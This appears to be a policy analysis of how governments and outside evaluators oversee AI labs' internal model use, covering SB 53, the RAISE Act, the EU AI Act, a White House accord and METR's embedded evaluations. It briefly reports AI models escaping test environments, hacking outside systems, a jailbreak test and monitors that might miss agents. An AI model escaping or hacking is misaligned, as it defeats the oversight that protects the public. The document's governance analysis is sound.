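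Machines of this size can support a great deal of useful research, though they can't close the gap at the frontier. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of what a smaller developer can do. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. Because the institute publishes its data and code, other researchers can find out which steps improved the results.

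It is less clear that public computing keeps people in universities. The number of new PhDs taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 103 in 2023, before the American pilot began, and the largest British machine opened too late to affect the figures. More university jobs or a change in what graduates wanted could explain the rise just as well.

Higher public pay has had some success in attracting AI experts. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, far more than most British civil servants earn. After inflation, that is close to what an average AI researcher in American industry earned in the 2010s. The institute hired experienced people from the labs, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, as chief scientist. It can't match what the top 1% of AI researchers earn, but it can offer ordinary good researchers a decent salary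 and the chance to test several companies' models, which no single lab can offer.

Governments outside the United States may also find it easier to recruit AI experts now. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. Some of those who stay away will join companies elsewhere, but others might work for a public institute if it hired quickly and paid well.

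Secondments, in which a lab lends staff to a government for a year or two, would bring in more recent knowledge, but the staff would expect to return to the company they are judging. Ordinary job changes already raise this problem. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, later led AI safety at the American institute, and now sits on OpenAI's board. Excluding former lab employees would have cut the government off from one of the field's best-known safety researchers. A more practical rule would let such people design tests and explain how labs work, but bar them from deciding cases involving a recent or likely future employer.

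Access for outside researchers has produced the clearest results, but it reaches the fewest people. One METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal security within weeks, and the British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test. Free accounts like those OpenAI offered to scientists reach far more people but give access only to public models.

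Thorough inspection still requires people who know what to look for. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal tools. If each of the five labs with the most computing power had a team of that size, that would take 30 people, more than three times the number of new AI PhDs who went into government in the United States and Canada in 2024.

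## What governments and outside evaluators can see and stop

California law requires large labs to tell the state about risks from their internal models, and a few outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic. The US government has shown that it can keep a new model from the public. But as of December 2026, no government had a tested procedure for stopping a lab's staff from using a model the lab had already built.

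### The laws on internal use

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws relevant to internal use, but New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, once a lab uses a model "extensively" | Yes, in the same words, for models with some connection to New York | Probably, but nobody has tested this |
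| What must a lab report? | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and serious incidents | The same | A general safety framework and serious incidents, plus a detailed report on any model it puts on the market |
| To whom? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state's Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office |
| How often? | Every three months, and within 15 days of an incident | Every three months, and within 72 hours of an incident | After incidents and material changes |
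| Can officials halt internal use? | The law sets out no procedure | The law sets out no procedure | They can restrict or recall a model on the market, which may not reach internal use |

California has the most explicit rules already in force. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses the risk of catastrophe from its internal models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The developer also sends the state confidential summaries every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes. The rules also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm.

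The public learns much less than the state does. SB 53 requires a lab to publish a report on a new model only when it gives outsiders access. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the serious incidents it has reviewed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, this information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn that a model escaped its test environment but not whose model it was.

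Under *California SB 53* (2025), the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in that much in about eight minutes, so a lab that obeys the law probably does so for other reasons, such as its reputation or the fear of stricter rules. The law acknowledges that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

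New York copied much of California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the RAISE Act closer to that law and gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to write detailed rules. Large labs will also have to register with the department before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew every two years. The final act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California protects employees who assess serious risks and requires large labs to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

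European law is harder to interpret. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market, which seems to leave out internal models. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the act, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use, and staff normally use a model through a system that gives it tools and access to the company's code. Kwon and Casper therefore think the act covers most internal models that companies use for real work. They also think a lab couldn't rely on the exemption for scientific research if it was using the model to develop commercial products.

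On this interpretation, the rules apply when a lab puts the system into service in the EU. A lab might escape them, at least for a while, by letting only its American offices use a new model.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when the developer puts the model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. This seems inconsistent with the recital, because if internal use can count as putting a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then too. A regulator or court would have to settle the question.

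The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than California's, but they were designed for products on sale, and it isn't clear what it would mean to recall a model that has never left the lab's own machines.

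### How an internal model can escape the rules

Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the laws set no threshold for how long or how heavily staff must use a model, or how far the company must rely on it, before the duties begin. If 50 researchers let a new model run experiments day and night while the other 5,000 employees keep using the old one, the lab could say that only 1% of its staff use the new model, or that the new model does most of the research team's work. New York's regulator may be able to set a threshold.

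The laws also work best for products that change in distinct steps. A public model needs to stay fairly stable because customers build software around it, but a lab can train an internal model further every day, connect it to other systems or split it into several versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a lab that assesses a model in January and changes it daily in February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the lab may have judged each change too small to report. The European rules respond to changes such as new tools or more computing power, which should work better than a fixed date. However, the developer still decides whether a change undermines its earlier safety case.

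Regulators have trouble noticing a model that is used only inside a company, because it has no customers to complain about it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials often have to know that a model exists before they can demand information about it. A proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy ask for a model's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to find out which companies to ask. New York's register will identify the companies but not the models they use internally.

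Officials learn from an incident report that something went wrong, but not how the lab normally uses its models, so they can't easily tell whether the incident was a freak accident or the result of months of careless practice. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

Even so, the quarterly summaries are useful. California receives them at least as often as Anthropic publishes its own risk reports, which come out every three to six months. They could also give the state a written record to compare with the lab's later statements, although officials receive only the lab's summary, not the test results behind it.

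### Federal control over releases

The US government has intervened more forcefully than these laws would suggest, but mainly when models are released. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before launch, but said it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

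Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. A lab that has seen the government remove a competitor's product has good reason to get approval before launching its own, even if no law requires it. Under a licensing system, companies normally know what standard they must meet and how to appeal. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials held a model back because of a test result, a diplomatic concern or a quarrel with the company.

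Access 30 days before launch also comes late if the worry is internal use. For Fable 5, the government would have got access on 10 May at the earliest, when Anthropic's staff had already been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model of about the same strength, for 75 days. The delay depends heavily on what counts as a launch. If giving Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April had counted, officials could have seen it from 8 March, only 12 days after wide staff use began. Anthropic doesn't plan to release its Models 1 and 2 at all, so a rule based on launch dates would never apply to them.

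Taking a model off the market doesn't remove it from the company's own machines. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, so in principle an order could apply to some of a lab's employees. That would be an odd way to supervise AI research, because it would restrict staff based on their nationality instead of what they were doing with the model.

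Letting a government see models early and delay their launch may also widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. During the 30 days, officials and the lab have a model that the public lacks, and a delay extends that period. Forethought's worry about a head of state with exclusive access is relevant here, and its remedy of informing legislators from all the major parties would apply too.

### The White House accord

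On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

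1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that managers act on them.

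The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so the accord applies to models the public can't use, which the federal pre-release framework largely doesn't cover. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or the public what the auditor found.

The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who opposes Amodei's plan for regulation, treated the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

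Basu notes that on the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, people at OpenAI had seen the problem but lacked the power to make their managers deal with it. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have helped, if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive. The public learned of the warnings from a newspaper, and regulators can't rely on the press to uncover such problems.

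### How labs managed internal use in 2025

The accord goes beyond what some labs were doing a year earlier. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked leading companies how they managed broad internal use of their models. One had no formal risk requirements for such use, while another required as much effort as for a public release. One company had completed outside testing before broad internal use began, another only afterwards, and a third had finished the evaluations for certain risks beforehand.

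OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, which calls for extra safeguards during development once a model reaches, or seems likely to reach, "Critical" capability. These safeguards apply even if OpenAI never releases the model, but the company said it had no such models yet. Two companies told the institute that they restricted staff access to helpful-only versions, which lack the usual safeguards. Only one selected the option of logging all internal use and keeping the records for at least 30 days.

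These were the companies' own descriptions, and they are now dated. They are still a useful baseline, because an investigator who wanted to know what a model had done inside a lab two months earlier would have needed those records.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Outside testers used to see mainly the final version of a model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on things a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the lab monitors every copy and how staff respond to alarms.

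In early 2026, before the autumn commitments, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose. The testing was important because it covered four competitors at once, so readers could learn something about the industry as well as about one unusually open company.

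In September several labs went further and promised evaluators access close to an employee's. By early December, Anthropic had described the most developed arrangements. It announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September and the start of METR's access on 15 October. It also said it was working with SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Apollo Research said it was preparing to do embedded work. Other companies had made the same promise, and some, including OpenAI, had published principles for outside assessments, which do not by themselves give evaluators this access.

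Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators will be able to follow decisions about how to build and deploy models, and talk directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice the 2025 budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

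An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may not want to alarm its customers or upset a major supplier. METR's agreement is unpaid, which removes one source of pressure but leaves METR with far fewer resources.

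*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require redactions, so METR might be able to announce that a model is dangerous but not explain why.

Three pieces of METR's work on Anthropic from that autumn show how much the terms vary. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined what Anthropic's August report said about models with unintended goals. Other METR staff reviewed the part of the August report on automated AI research.

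| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.2 | The model through an API, and some company information | Review and edit it before METR approved the final version |
| Review of the section on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Block publication or remove any part, though it removed nothing |
| Review of the section on AI research | The internal report and extensive other company data | Remove non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

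The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was also slow to reach the public. METR made its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, the day the model came out. For almost seven weeks, only METR and Anthropic knew that METR had found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and that it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR also disclosed in the evaluation that it had tested what its later study calls an early version of Model 3. Outsiders learned only from this remark which product one of the study's unnamed models had become. The remark also makes it less likely that Model 4, the strongest snapshot in the study, was Mythos 5.2.

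Good inspections require more than access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that labs make specific claims about safety, and that evaluators test those claims and publish their findings. For example, a lab might claim that its monitors examine every action its agents take on company computers. An evaluator could look for agents that the monitors miss, and one clear exception would disprove the claim. The result would be much more informative than a general judgement that the lab takes safety seriously.

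Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the lab gives the findings little weight in its decisions. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can tell managers and, within the limits on sensitive information, the public. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so the company would still decide whether to stop. Publicity can be a strong threat to a company that is selling shares, but it works more slowly than a regulator's order.

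### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much outsiders depend on what a company chooses to publish. In the 186-page public version, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

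On the question of how much AI was speeding up its research, however, the public and private versions gave different impressions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares them:

| Public version | Private version |
|---|---|
| AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The central estimate was just below 2 |
| | Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low |
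| | It was still "plausible" that the true figure was above 2 |

METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader might reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5 and thought there was more time before research reached twice its old pace. California's ban on false or misleading statements would probably be hard to apply here, because the company could point out that its best estimate was below 2. An evaluator with the private version could correct the impression, but a regulator with only a summary might have repeated it.

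METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and it released Fable 5.2 four days later.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, automating research. METR (2026) thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with crude response options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. It had also neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's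 release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

The miscounted answer was a small error, and Anthropic deserves credit for inviting the reviewers who found it. But a reader with only the published summary could hardly have spotted it. Labs that don't invite reviewers may make similar mistakes without anyone outside knowing.

Five days after METR's review of the August report, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Investors could read the conclusion but could not check the forecasts behind it.
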